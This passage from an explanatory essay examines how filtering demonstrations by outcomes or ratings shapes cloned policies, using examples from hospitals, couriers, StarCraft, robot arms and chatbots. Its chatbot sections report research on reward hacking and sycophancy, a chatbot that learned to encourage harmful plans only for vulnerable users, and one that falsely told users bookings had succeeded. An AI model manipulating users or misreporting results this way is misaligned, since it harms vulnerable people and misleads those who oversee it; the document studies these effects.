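Another approach is to filter patients instead of doctors, by keeping the records of those who survived and copying their treatment. This is unreliable when doctors choose treatments according to how ill the patient is. For example, doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, give the strongest treatment to the patients most likely to die.

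Suppose a drug does nothing for milder cases of sepsis but saves some of the severe ones.

| Severity | Patients | Share given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 800 | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Severe | 200 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Only 72% of patients who got the drug survived, compared with 92% of those who didn't, so the drug looks harmful. If the records include severity, filtering for survivors still works. The drug was given to 80% of all severe patients and 86% of severe patients who survived, so a clone learns to give it to severe patients slightly more often. If the records omit severity, they show only that 24% of all patients and 20% of survivors got the drug. A clone trained on the survivors' records would then give it to 20% of patients regardless of need, and 44% of severe patients would survive, down from 56% under the doctors.

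Most of that loss comes from the missing information, since a clone trained on every record would do almost as badly. The filter adds to the loss by making the clone give the drug less often, and a stronger learning method would increase this effect. A method that chose the treatment with the highest survival rate would never give the drug.

Adding a million more patients would not change these percentages. Real charts record much about severity, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, but a doctor at the bedside may also react to a patient's colour or confusion that nobody wrote down. Courier logs can have the same gap. If drivers take the slow back road when they see ice, and the log doesn't record ice, the back road will look worse than it is.

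New data from the clone can reveal the error. A clone that cannot detect severity gives the drug without regard to it, as a randomised trial would. In its records, 88% of patients given the drug would survive, compared with 84% of the others, so the drug would correctly appear helpful. Hospitals can't ethically use a bad policy to get this information, so they run controlled trials. A courier company could assign some routes at random at little cost.

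### Adjust, average, then score the decision

A company that wants to learn from skilled drivers should first adjust for the difficulty of each trip. It can predict the trip's result from facts that were fixed before the driver had any influence, such as the district, the number of parcels and the weather, and then record how far the actual result was above or below the prediction. The prediction should leave out facts that the driver helped to cause, such as the number of emergency stops. Similarly, adjusting a hospital's results for patients' condition before admission avoids excusing complications that the hospital caused.

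The next step is to average these differences over many trips and shrink the average to allow for luck. Suppose two drivers make 25 trips each. A suburban driver delivers 92% of parcels on time against a prediction of 94%, and a driver in the old town delivers 84% against a prediction of 79%. If a single trip varies by 10 points by chance, the average of 25 varies by 2. If drivers' true skill also varies by 2 points, half of each difference is probably luck. The best estimate then puts the suburban driver 1 point below average and the old town driver 2.5 points above, although the suburban driver's raw on-time rate is 8 points higher.

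That ranks drivers, but skilled drivers also take gambles that happen to pay off. So the last step is to score each decision by the average result of everyone who made the same choice in a similar situation. In the gambling task, every play of the losing gamble then scores −2.5, including the plays that won, and the safe action scores 1. Filtering for the highest scores leaves only the safe action, so the clone earns 1 every time.

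These averages are also partly luck, and picking the highest favours routes that got lucky. If ten routes are equally fast and the company's estimate for each is typically off by 2 minutes, the best-looking route will appear about 3 minutes faster than it is. Nine times as many trips on each route would reduce this error from about 3 minutes to 1. If drivers choose a route too rarely to collect that many trips, the company can shrink its estimate towards the average for the situation, as it did for the drivers.

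## Choosing the raters and correcting their biases

Averaging many ratings removes random errors, but not a preference that most raters share. Suppose couriers sound the horn on arrival on half their trips. Customers like the warning and give five stars to 80% of those trips and 70% of the others. Neighbours may hate the horn, but they aren't asked to rate the trips. Keeping only five-star trips raises the share with the horn from 50% to 53%. After ten rounds of filtering, each using recordings of the latest clone, the van would sound its horn on 79% of trips.

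### Lower ratings for the same work

Some preferences concern the worker rather than the work. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of 25 restaurants in the American Pacific Northwest, in which Kamalahmadi, Zhou and a colleague linked 259,281 customer surveys to the server at each table. The restaurants assigned customers to servers in rotation, so all servers faced a similar mix of people, and the researchers adjusted for experience, speed, sales and workload. White women and minority servers of both sexes still got ratings 1.0% to 1.3% lower than white men. The gap was about 0.1 points on the survey's 0-to-10 scale, enough to move a server from the 50th percentile to the 42nd.

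The researchers couldn't observe a server's manner or accent, so they also adjusted for each server's past ratings, which should reflect any lasting skill at pleasing customers. This makes the test cautious, because past ratings already contain some of the bias and adjusting for them would tend to hide it.

A 2025 study in *Nature* by Jun, Botelho, Humes and DeCelles suggests that the rating scale can affect racial bias. The study used records from a home-services platform in the United States and Canada, where ratings helped to set workers' pay. According to *Thumbs Up*, a summary by Rice Business, the data covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings. White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned. The racial gap disappeared among new workers after the platform replaced the stars with a thumbs-up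 or thumbs-down, without announcing the change.

The researchers offer an explanation in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. On a five-star scale, a customer with a mild bias can give four stars and still feel generous, although four is a low score on a platform where most ratings are five. With a thumbs up or down, the customer judges only whether the work was good. In follow-up experiments, people who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower star ratings. This effect was weaker with thumbs, and also when the researchers kept the stars but told people to consider only whether the work was good or bad. The field data cover one platform and only male workers, but the experiments support the same conclusion.

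The fairer thumbs scale makes filtering weaker because more jobs pass. About 95% of thumbs pointed up, whereas about 85% of customers had given five stars. Filtering can multiply an action's share by at most one divided by the pass rate, so keeping only thumbs-up jobs could raise that share by at most 5%, compared with 18% for five-star jobs. Ranking workers by their share of thumbs-up would select more strongly, but it could bring back some of the bias. Over 100 jobs, chance moves a worker's thumbs-up share by about 2 percentage points, and the remaining racial difference (95.9% against 95.4%) is a quarter of that. The old five-star gap of at least 3.5 points was about as large as the chance variation in five-star shares.

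A bias can also depend on how well the work went. *You drive like a girl* (Roddel, 2020) reports an experiment in which 919 people imagined a ride with a male or female driver and then rated it. They rated men and women equally after a good ride, but rated women lower after a bad one. If real passengers do the same, a filter that deletes the worst-rated trips would remove more of women's mistakes than men's, while one that keeps only the best-rated trips would treat men and women about equally.

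Outsiders find it hard to measure racial bias in ride-hailing ratings because the companies hold the data. Morris (2016) describes an argument by Levy, Barocas and colleagues that Uber's ratings let customers act on prejudices that the law forbids the company to act on. Thomas Liu sued Uber for using star ratings to dismiss drivers, and offered a survey of about 20,000 drivers as evidence. A federal judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the claim for lack of a factual basis (*Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, 2022). An appeals panel also wanted data showing a significant racial disparity. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission objected in a brief that this was too much to demand so early in a case (EEOC, 2024).

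### How a strict cutoff enlarges the gap

In the restaurant study, the gap was about 0.2 standard deviations of servers' average ratings. Suppose customers rate one group of couriers 0.2 standard deviations lower than an equally skilled group, and ratings follow a bell curve. The last column assumes both groups make the same number of trips.

| Higher-rated group's trips that pass | Lower-rated group's trips that pass | Lower-rated group's share of the kept trips |
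|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 46% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 41% |
| 3.0% | 1.9% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 33% |

The difference in ratings is the same in every row, but the lower-rated group's trips are 16% less likely to pass at the first cutoff and 38% less likely at the 3% cutoff. A bell curve thins out faster further from its centre, so the same shift removes a larger fraction of the trips near a strict cutoff.

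Although a driverless van has no race, racial bias in couriers' ratings can still affect the habits it learns. Suppose couriers in the lower-rated group wait at the door for slow-moving customers on 60% of trips and those in the other group on 20%, and waiting has no effect on ratings. Couriers wait on 40% of trips in the full data, but on 35% after the 3% cutoff. The van learns to wait less often because customers give lower ratings to the group that waits more. If the lower-rated group also works mostly in one part of town, the van gets fewer examples of those streets.

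Collecting more ratings per driver makes this problem slightly worse, because averaging shrinks the random spread in ratings but not the bias. In the earlier example where luck and skill contributed equally to a single rating, averaging nine ratings per driver would lower the pass rate at the 3% cutoff from 1.9% to 1.6%.

When filtering is repeated, prejudice against some of the couriers acts mainly in the first round, because customers in later rounds are rating a van. A preference for a style of behaviour acts in every round, as with the horn. If the van used a cloned voice, prejudice could also affect later rounds, because customers could still hear the original speakers' accents.

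### What passengers notice

Passengers can rate only what they notice, and they seem to notice delay more than danger. In *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019) matched passengers' ratings of over two million Uber trips in Chicago with data from sensors in the drivers' phones. They compared trips by the same driver and adjusted for route and time of week. Passengers gave very slightly lower ratings when drivers braked hard, accelerated hard or handled their phones. An increase of one standard deviation in hard braking lowered the average rating by 0.004 stars. Taking longer than estimated lowered it by 0.023 stars, though the paper doesn't explicitly state that this figure is also for an increase of one standard deviation.

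The racial gap on the home-services platform, 0.07 stars, is about 17 times the effect of hard braking on Uber ratings. The comparison is rough because the services differ, but a filter based on stars could easily depend more on a driver's race than on how hard the driver brakes.

Passengers' preferences also changed with the time of day. Outside the morning rush, they gave slightly lower ratings when a driver's fastest stretches were very fast for the road. During the morning rush, they no longer minded this and objected more to slow stretches. Filtering by their ratings would therefore teach the van to hurry when people are walking to school. Uber's drivers may already have learned to hurry at rush hour. Athey and colleagues found that they braked and accelerated less sharply than taxi drivers overall, but that the difference shrank in rush hour, which is consistent with drivers responding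 to impatient passengers.

Passengers rated only 29.8% of the trips, and they were more likely to rate a trip after hard braking or a delay. The unrated trips were therefore probably a little better than the rated ones, so a company that discards them loses some examples of good driving.

Passengers may also blame a driver for something that happened before the driver arrived. Kapoor and Tucker (2017), in *How do Platform Participants respond to an Unfair Rating?*, studied more than 500,000 rides on a taxi platform in Chandigarh, India. In about 3% of them, the platform had sent a replacement driver after another driver cancelled. The replacements were less likely to get five stars, presumably because their passengers were already annoyed. Drivers saw each rating before their next ride, and after an undeserved low rating of this kind they were less likely to get five stars on the next ride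 too. If they drove worse because they were upset, as Kapoor and Tucker believe, an unfair rating also lowers the quality of the next recording.

### Long answers and warm goodbyes

Chatbot users have style preferences that filtering can easily train into a model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, partly by filtered cloning. For each real conversation, a model writes several replies and a reward model (a network trained to predict raters' judgements) scores them. Meta keeps the best reply for training if its score is high enough.

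Nie and colleagues tested models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up, and found several biases. Users often didn't react to a clarifying question but gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so the models scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots flatter people and wish them good night. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied between, for example, romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could predict reactions from the topic without judging the reply. Meta decided to use these predictions only to help rank candidate replies, and not as a reward in reinforcement learning, which would have exploited the biases more strongly.

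*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a rarer signal, the heart or "Love" reaction, which users of Meta's assistant gave to about 0.1% of messages. Training only on messages that got a heart can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour. Suppose 2% of messages are warm farewells and 1% of those get a heart. Farewells would then make up 20% of the messages with hearts (0.02 × 0.01 / 0.001), and a chatbot cloned from those messages would say goodbye ten times as often as before.

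Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts instead of directly cloning the messages that had them. They then had the chatbot write four replies to each prompt and trained it on the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. They also scored helpfulness and safety separately. When the heart score had a weight of 0.1, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, users gave 9.7% more hearts. At a weight of 0.3, they gave 28% more, but the helpfulness score fell further. Safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights. Optimizing too strongly for the heart score made the chatbot keep writing things like "Bye! Sending Love!"

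Raters also reward agreement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that reward models learn to score answers higher when they match the user's opinion, even when the user is wrong. It adds that larger models flatter more because they are better at working out what the user believes. If so, progress in AI will make this bias worse unless the ratings improve.

### When a few users are enough

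A small minority of raters can teach a model harmful behavior even when most raters prefer something better. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot "therapist" that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most preferred sensible advice, but a few, whom the researchers described as gullible or dependent, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

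This can happen because the filtering formula applies separately in each situation, and a chatbot's situation includes what it knows about the user. Suppose a chatbot encourages harmful plans in 1% of its replies. Vulnerable users approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of sensible ones, while other users approve of 10% and 60%. Each round of filtering triples the odds of encouragement for vulnerable users and divides those odds by six for everyone else.

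| Rounds of filtering | Encouragement for vulnerable users (2% of all users) | Encouragement for all users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 71% | 1.4% |

After three rounds, a company that looked only at the average would think the chatbot had become safer.

Williams and colleagues mostly used a training method that learns from both good and bad ratings, but they got similar preliminary results from a variant of expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own best attempts. They also tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but not always. In a booking task where the booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their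 booking had succeeded. When it trained without the harmful conversations, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training can do with exploitable ratings, but not how many real users give them. Some evidence from real users came five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI used the ratings for reward training, not for filtering. Its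 earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Adjusting the ratings

The simplest correction is to calibrate each rater by subtracting their average rating and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose a strict customer gives five stars to 20% of deliveries and a generous one gives five stars to 90%, and both give four stars to the rest. A five becomes +2 from the strict customer and +0.33 from the generous one, while a four becomes −0.5 from the strict customer and −3 from the generous one. Calibration matters most when most ratings are near the top of the scale, since a delivery may then miss five stars only because the customer was strict.

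Calibration requires many ratings from each customer, and most people don't rate many deliveries. It also doesn't remove prejudice from the ratings. If a customer rates one group of couriers lower than another, the gap remains after the company subtracts that customer's average.

Calibrating each customer's ratings against their other ratings can also hide bad service. According to InfoNegocios Miami's *People of color get so used to discrimination in stores*, researchers found that customers from racial and ethnic minorities rate poor service less harshly than white customers do. A filter on raw ratings would then keep more examples of poor service from minority neighbourhoods, and the van could learn to serve those neighbourhoods worse. Calibration wouldn't reveal this, because it discards the average quality of service each customer gets.

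A company can instead train a model of the raters and use it to score every trip, including those nobody rated. Athey and colleagues built such a score, which predicts a trip's rating only from speed, braking, acceleration and phone use. They compared each driver's trips with one another, so anything constant about a driver, including race, had no direct effect on the score. But some bias could remain if passengers lower women's ratings more than men's for the same mistake. The score also reflects passengers' preference for hurrying in the morning, and it leaves out courtesy.

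Rater models go out of date, too. One of Meta's preference models matched annotators' choices in 72.5% of comparisons collected by September 2024, but in only 57.5% of those from late December. Developers can also train a chatbot too heavily against such a model. In one release, a reward model scored the new chatbot's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from Meta's internal testing. In live use, engagement among active users fell by 2.9% on one measure. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of conversations, as a warning.

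The most direct way to correct prejudice is to select within groups. If the two groups of couriers in the earlier example are equally skilled, keeping the top 3% of each removes the effect of a constant gap, and the same is true at any other cutoff. But if part of the gap reflects a real difference in the work, the company will keep some weaker trips and discard some better ones. The company also has to know which group each courier belongs to. The restaurant researchers used software to infer race from names, and one of the programs had an average accuracy of about 75% across American ethnic groups. If a quarter of the labels were wrong in a comparison of two equally large groups, the measured gap would be half the true gap, so subtracting it would remove only half the bias. Using race or sex to adjust scores can also raise legal problems, especially if the company uses the same scores to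 decide pay or dismissals.

Grouping by task avoids these problems and can correct other biases. Nie and colleagues at Meta wanted to find the conversations that their chatbot handled badly, so they first picked those whose replies had the lowest average scores. But their reward model gave lower scores to long conversations whatever their quality, so this method picked four times too many role-play and romance prompts. They switched to prompts where the scores of different replies varied most, because all replies to a prompt follow a conversation of the same length.

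### Changing what raters see and score

A company could also hide the feature that triggers the bias, for example by showing raters a recording of the road without the driver's name, face or voice. This works for judging driving, but not for customer ratings, because customers have already met the courier. It also doesn't work for judging courtesy, because raters need to hear the courier.

Hiding a feature from the rater doesn't always stop a model from learning it. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they now clean those messages too. They also check whether accepted and rejected replies differ in length, emojis and stock phrases, and leave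 out pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis.

Raters sometimes need more information. In the restaurant study, the researchers linked racial bias to customers' uncertainty about the service, and recommended showing diners a server's experience and training. They expected this to reduce the gap between men and women less, since they attributed that gap to beliefs about status. A courier company could tell a customer that the delay was due to an earlier cancellation, not the driver at the door. Collecting more ratings from users whom the model serves badly can also help. Meta's reward model scored English replies higher even when users wrote in Hindi. After Meta collected extra comparisons to correct this and retrained the chatbot on failed conversations, the chatbot replied in the wrong language 1.5% of the time on a difficult test, down from 75%.

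Separate scores keep a pleasant quality from hiding a serious fault. The courier company could ask customers about courtesy, take punctuality from the van's log, and have someone check camera footage for traffic violations. Han and colleagues needed separate scores because their heart model gave the chatbot lower scores for refusing dangerous requests. Users rarely send hearts after a refusal. They tried removing such examples from the heart model's training data, which had little effect, and then relied on the safety score to compensate.

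Someone must still decide how much each score counts. Han and colleagues chose a weight of 0.1 for hearts because it reduced helpfulness only slightly, which is a judgement about what users should want as well as what they do want. Setting a minimum for each score avoids having to decide how much of one score makes up for less of another, but it leaves fewer trips, as the combined test of stars and true success did earlier. If the courtesy score is biased, separating it from the others does not remove the bias.

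### Expert raters and representative ones

Experts can judge things that customers don't know to look for. A driving instructor watching a recording can see that a driver checked a blind spot, and a doctor can tell that a reassuring answer is wrong. Companies can also train experts to apply a written standard, as Tesla does with the labelers who rate human driving. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators because they could control the quality of the annotators' judgements, whereas users' reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

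Experts are also harder to manipulate individually. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Such weaknesses do exist, and Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval led models to mislead annotators about factual questions and computer code.

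Experts and users disagreed about OpenAI's withdrawn update. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and did not identify flattery as the problem. A trial with a small number of users went well, so OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The case shows that a favourable average from users can hide something experts notice, though one case can't show that experts are usually right.

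Ordinary users also have a strong claim to be the raters. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may have different priorities from the people who use the product. Across ten versions of the assistant, the average predicted heart score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts from real users. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later. Neither result shows that hearts measure what is good for users, because people may return to an assistant that flatters them.

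The people who leave ratings are not a representative sample of users. Riders rated under a third of Uber trips, 18% of diners completed the restaurant survey, and hearts appeared on one message in a thousand. To get a representative panel, the company would have to choose people at random and persuade them to answer. For a courier van, the panel should also include people who never order a parcel, such as cyclists and the neighbours who hear the horn.

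A company must also decide whether to pay several raters to judge the same item. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare each of a set of paired replies, then trained reward models on the results and tested them on pairs where all three annotators had agreed. An untrained model chose the same reply as the annotators 66.8% of the time. A model trained only on unanimous pairs did so 70.9% of the time, and one trained on all pairs, using one annotator's label chosen at random for each, did so 71.0% of the time. Throwing out disputed pairs brought no benefit, although the unanimous set was smaller, so each of its pairs may have been more useful for training. When the test used one randomly chosen label per pair, the trained models looked barely better than the untrained one. For matters of taste, a company could therefore collect single ratings of many items for training and save repeated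 ratings for its tests. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual accuracy may need stricter agreement.

Experts seem better suited to judge whether a courier drove safely and legally, since customers see little of the evidence. A representative group is better placed to judge whether the service was pleasant, or how much delay is worth accepting for a quieter street. A single star rating from customers who choose to respond combines all of these judgments into one number and gives annoyed customers the most influence.

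## Selecting people, whole episodes or single moments

A company that trusts its ratings can use them to pick drivers, trips or moments within trips. Suppose two couriers, Ana and Ben, each drive 100 trips of ten stretches, and every stretch has one correct lane. Ana takes the correct lane 90% of the time and Ben 60%. Ana also drives along the edge of the cycle lane on every stretch, which Ben never does. This habit doesn't affect how a trip turns out.

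| What the company keeps | Stretches left | In the right lane | Crowding the cycle lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 75% | 50% |
| Ana's trips | 1,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Trips with at least eight right lanes | about 1,100 | 90% | 85% |
| Stretches in the right lane | 1,500 | 100% | 60% |

A clone of Ana copies everything Ana does, so it always crowds cyclists. Choosing good trips keeps about 17 of Ben's, but the average kept trip still contains one wrong lane. Choosing good stretches removes every wrong lane and leaves the most data, because it also uses the 600 stretches that Ben drove correctly. Ana's habit of crowding cyclists still becomes more common, since Ana drove more of the good stretches. The company would have to score distance from the cycle lane separately to prevent that.

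Finer selection also takes more work. Choosing between the drivers takes one comparison of averages, choosing trips takes 200 verdicts, and choosing stretches takes 2,000, each from someone who knows which lane was right.

The difference between choosing trips and choosing drivers shrinks as trips get longer. If each trip had 50 stretches and the company kept only trips where the driver chose the right lane on at least 40 of them, it would keep 99% of Ana's trips and fewer than 1% of Ben's. Luck averages out over a long trip, so filtering trips effectively selects the driver, along with that driver's habits.

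### StarCraft players and their wins

AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained it to imitate humans, using 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In one type of match, this second stage raised AlphaStar's win rate against the game's built-in elite bot from 87% to 96%. That stage selected for both stronger players and wins, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

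The rating condition selects strong players, and the win condition then removes games in which their opponents outplayed them. Filtering on wins alone would hardly favour strong players, because the game's official matchmaking system nearly always pairs players with similar ratings, so strong and weak players alike win about half their games. A rating builds up over many games, so it does distinguish strong players from weak ones.

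The resulting clones had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84% of human players but about 2,500 points below the weakest players in the second dataset. One likely reason is that mistakes accumulate over the thousands of actions in a game. AlphaStar later trained by reinforcement learning, mostly against versions of itself, which raised its average rating to about 6,050, above 99.8% of players. Vinyals and colleagues wanted the clone mainly as a varied starting point for that training, which may be why they began with such a broad group of players.

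Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, kept the 3,500 cutoff but dropped the second filter, so their 1.4 million games include the losing side of each. They gave the network the player's rating as an input during training, then set that input to its highest value when the network played. This resembles asking for a high return, except that the label describes a person rather than a game. A rating contains little information about luck in a particular game, so it comes close to meeting Paster and colleagues' condition for a label that a policy can reliably achieve. Policies conditioned on returns never beat the plain cloning baseline on this benchmark. Luck is a plausible reason, though several unrelated methods also failed to beat it. A weakness of using ratings is that a top player's blunders get the same label as that player's best moves.

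### Support agents and the assistant that learned from them

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies an AI assistant used by customer-support agents, with data from 5,172 agents working for a large American software company. The assistant reads each chat as it happens and suggests replies, which the agent can use, edit or ignore.

The assistant learned partly from the best agents, but its developers also used other agents' chats. They trained a GPT language model on a large set of conversations labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They also flagged conversations by agents whom the software company considered top performers. Further training favoured replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents, and discouraged unprofessional language. The training therefore used ratings of people,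 whole episodes and individual replies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that training on top performers' text let the system favour behaviour whose value is hard to measure, such as calming an angry customer, but they don't say how much weight the flag carried.

This is a good setting for judging people by results. The company assigned chats to whoever was free, so no agent consistently got easier customers. With about 580 chats per agent, luck changes an agent's share of solved problems by only about 1.6 percentage points.

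With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36%. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant's replies distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Some of the decline could also be regression to the mean, because the researchers picked the top group partly by its past scores on those same two measures. They averaged the scores over three months, which reduces this risk. They found no strong sign of regression in problems solved per hour, but that measure had not fallen.

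Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Some of what the weaker agents picked up was probably skill. For example, top agents ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but avoids work on the wrong problem. The assistant also suggested stock phrases associated with good outcomes, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". We can't tell from the chats alone whether such a phrase pleases customers or is just a habit of agents who are good at the job for other reasons.

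The study is strong evidence that the assistant helped, but weak evidence for selecting top performers, because every assistant in the study was trained with the flag. An assistant trained on all the successful chats might have done as well, as the recommender that learned from every clinician did at Stanford.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worry about later versions of the assistant. The best agents increased their use of its suggestions as quickly as everyone else, although they gained little from them. The developers use those agents' chats for further training, so if the experts stop working out their own answers, the chats will contain fewer new solutions and the assistant may get worse at new problems. There was no decline during the study, since agents who started with later versions gained about as much in their first month as agents who started with earlier ones. The researchers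 raise the possibility of paying workers for what they contribute to training. A courier company that gave its drivers route suggestions from the clone would face the same problem, because the best drivers' logs would gradually come to record the clone's choices instead of the drivers'.

### Six operators and a robot arm

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a set of recordings that many later studies of data selection use. Six operators steered a simulated robot arm by remote control. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of every task. In one task, the arm had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The table gives the success rates of policies cloned from different groups of operators. One type of clone reacts only to the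 current situation, and the other also remembers what has happened recently.

| Operators | Recordings | Clone without memory | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Two adequate | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Two experienced | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Experienced and inexperienced | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Experienced and adequate | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
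| One proficient operator (separate dataset) | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Whether to drop the weaker operators depends on the learner. Adding the inexperienced pair's recordings to the experienced pair's lowered the score of the clone without memory by 12 points and raised the score of the clone with memory by 7. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people don't act only on what is in front of them, and that different people solve a task in different ways. A clone with memory can probably tell which approach to the nut it has begun and continue it, while a clone without memory mixes the approaches.

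Skill still matters when the amount of data is equal. With 200 recordings, the clone with memory did 10 points better when trained on one proficient operator's data than on the best mixture. If a company can get more recordings from its best people, that looks better than adding recordings from weaker operators. All of these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested each policy many times during training and reported its best result.

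A pass-or-fail filter would have kept all 300 demonstrations here, because each ended with the nut on the rod. The operator's name still gave information about a demonstration's quality.

The reverse is true of another robomimic dataset, in which a single operator started from each of 100 positions twice, once placing a can in a bin and once tossing it outside. Selecting people can't help when there is only one, but deleting the failed episodes removes exactly the bad half. Mandlekar and colleagues trained six learning methods on all 200 recordings. The clone with memory succeeded 70% of the time, the best method 75%, and Conservative Q-Learning, which was supposed to learn from the failures, only 6%. A clone with memory trained only on the successes would probably have beaten all six, since one reached 92% on the same task from just 100 recordings by the inexperienced pair.

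### Tracing a policy's failures back to demonstrations

A demonstration can end well and still teach a policy something that makes it fail. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, developed a way to find such demonstrations. They train a policy on all the data, run it a number of times, and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. Then they use an influence function, a statistical tool that estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. For each moment in a demonstration and each moment in a test run, it estimates how much extra weight on the demonstrated action would raise the (log) probability of the action that the policy took in the run. The demonstration's score is

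average over test runs of (result × sum of these influences / number of steps)

Suppose a demonstration's influences add up to 4 per step in a run that succeeded and 10 per step in a run that failed. Its score is (4 − 10) / 2 = −3, so it is a candidate for deletion. Influence is calculated for each moment, but the company keeps or deletes the whole demonstration. Every moment is also scored by the result of its run, so a good move in a failed run counts against the demonstrations that taught it. This error shrinks as the number of runs grows. The ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 runs on two simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder one.

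Agia and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm, using 25 runs to score the demonstrations and 25 to test each policy. In one task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy slid the bin in every run and failed each time. Policies trained on the data CUPID chose succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

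In another task, the arm had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls happened more often in front of a white background. The policy learned this coincidence, so it often pulled horizontally when the background was white, and it succeeded 44% of the time. CUPID traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white, and a policy trained on the remaining data succeeded 84% of the time. Rating the demonstrators would not have revealed the problem, because they had done nothing wrong.

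The method depends on testing the policy under the conditions in which it will be used. If the researchers had tested it with the bin's original weight, sliding would have worked and demonstrations of sliding would have scored well. The method also doesn't determine how many demonstrations to keep, and that number varies a lot. On robomimic's simplest task, about 15% of the data was enough, while on the nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Because the method scores each demonstration separately, it can keep several that teach the same thing. Scoring takes about as much compute as training the policy.

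The ranking can be useful even if the company deletes nothing. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, treats the method as a way to diagnose a policy as well as choose its data. If a courier van keeps stopping in cycle lanes, the company could use the ranking to find the recorded trips that taught it to stop there.

### Who is good at what

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to find skilled behaviour without any ratings. Their method, ILEED, needs only to know who recorded each demonstration. It gives every person an expertise between 0 and 1, which can differ from one situation to another, and assumes that people act as follows:

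chance of an action = expertise × ideal policy's chance of it + (1 − expertise) / number of possible actions

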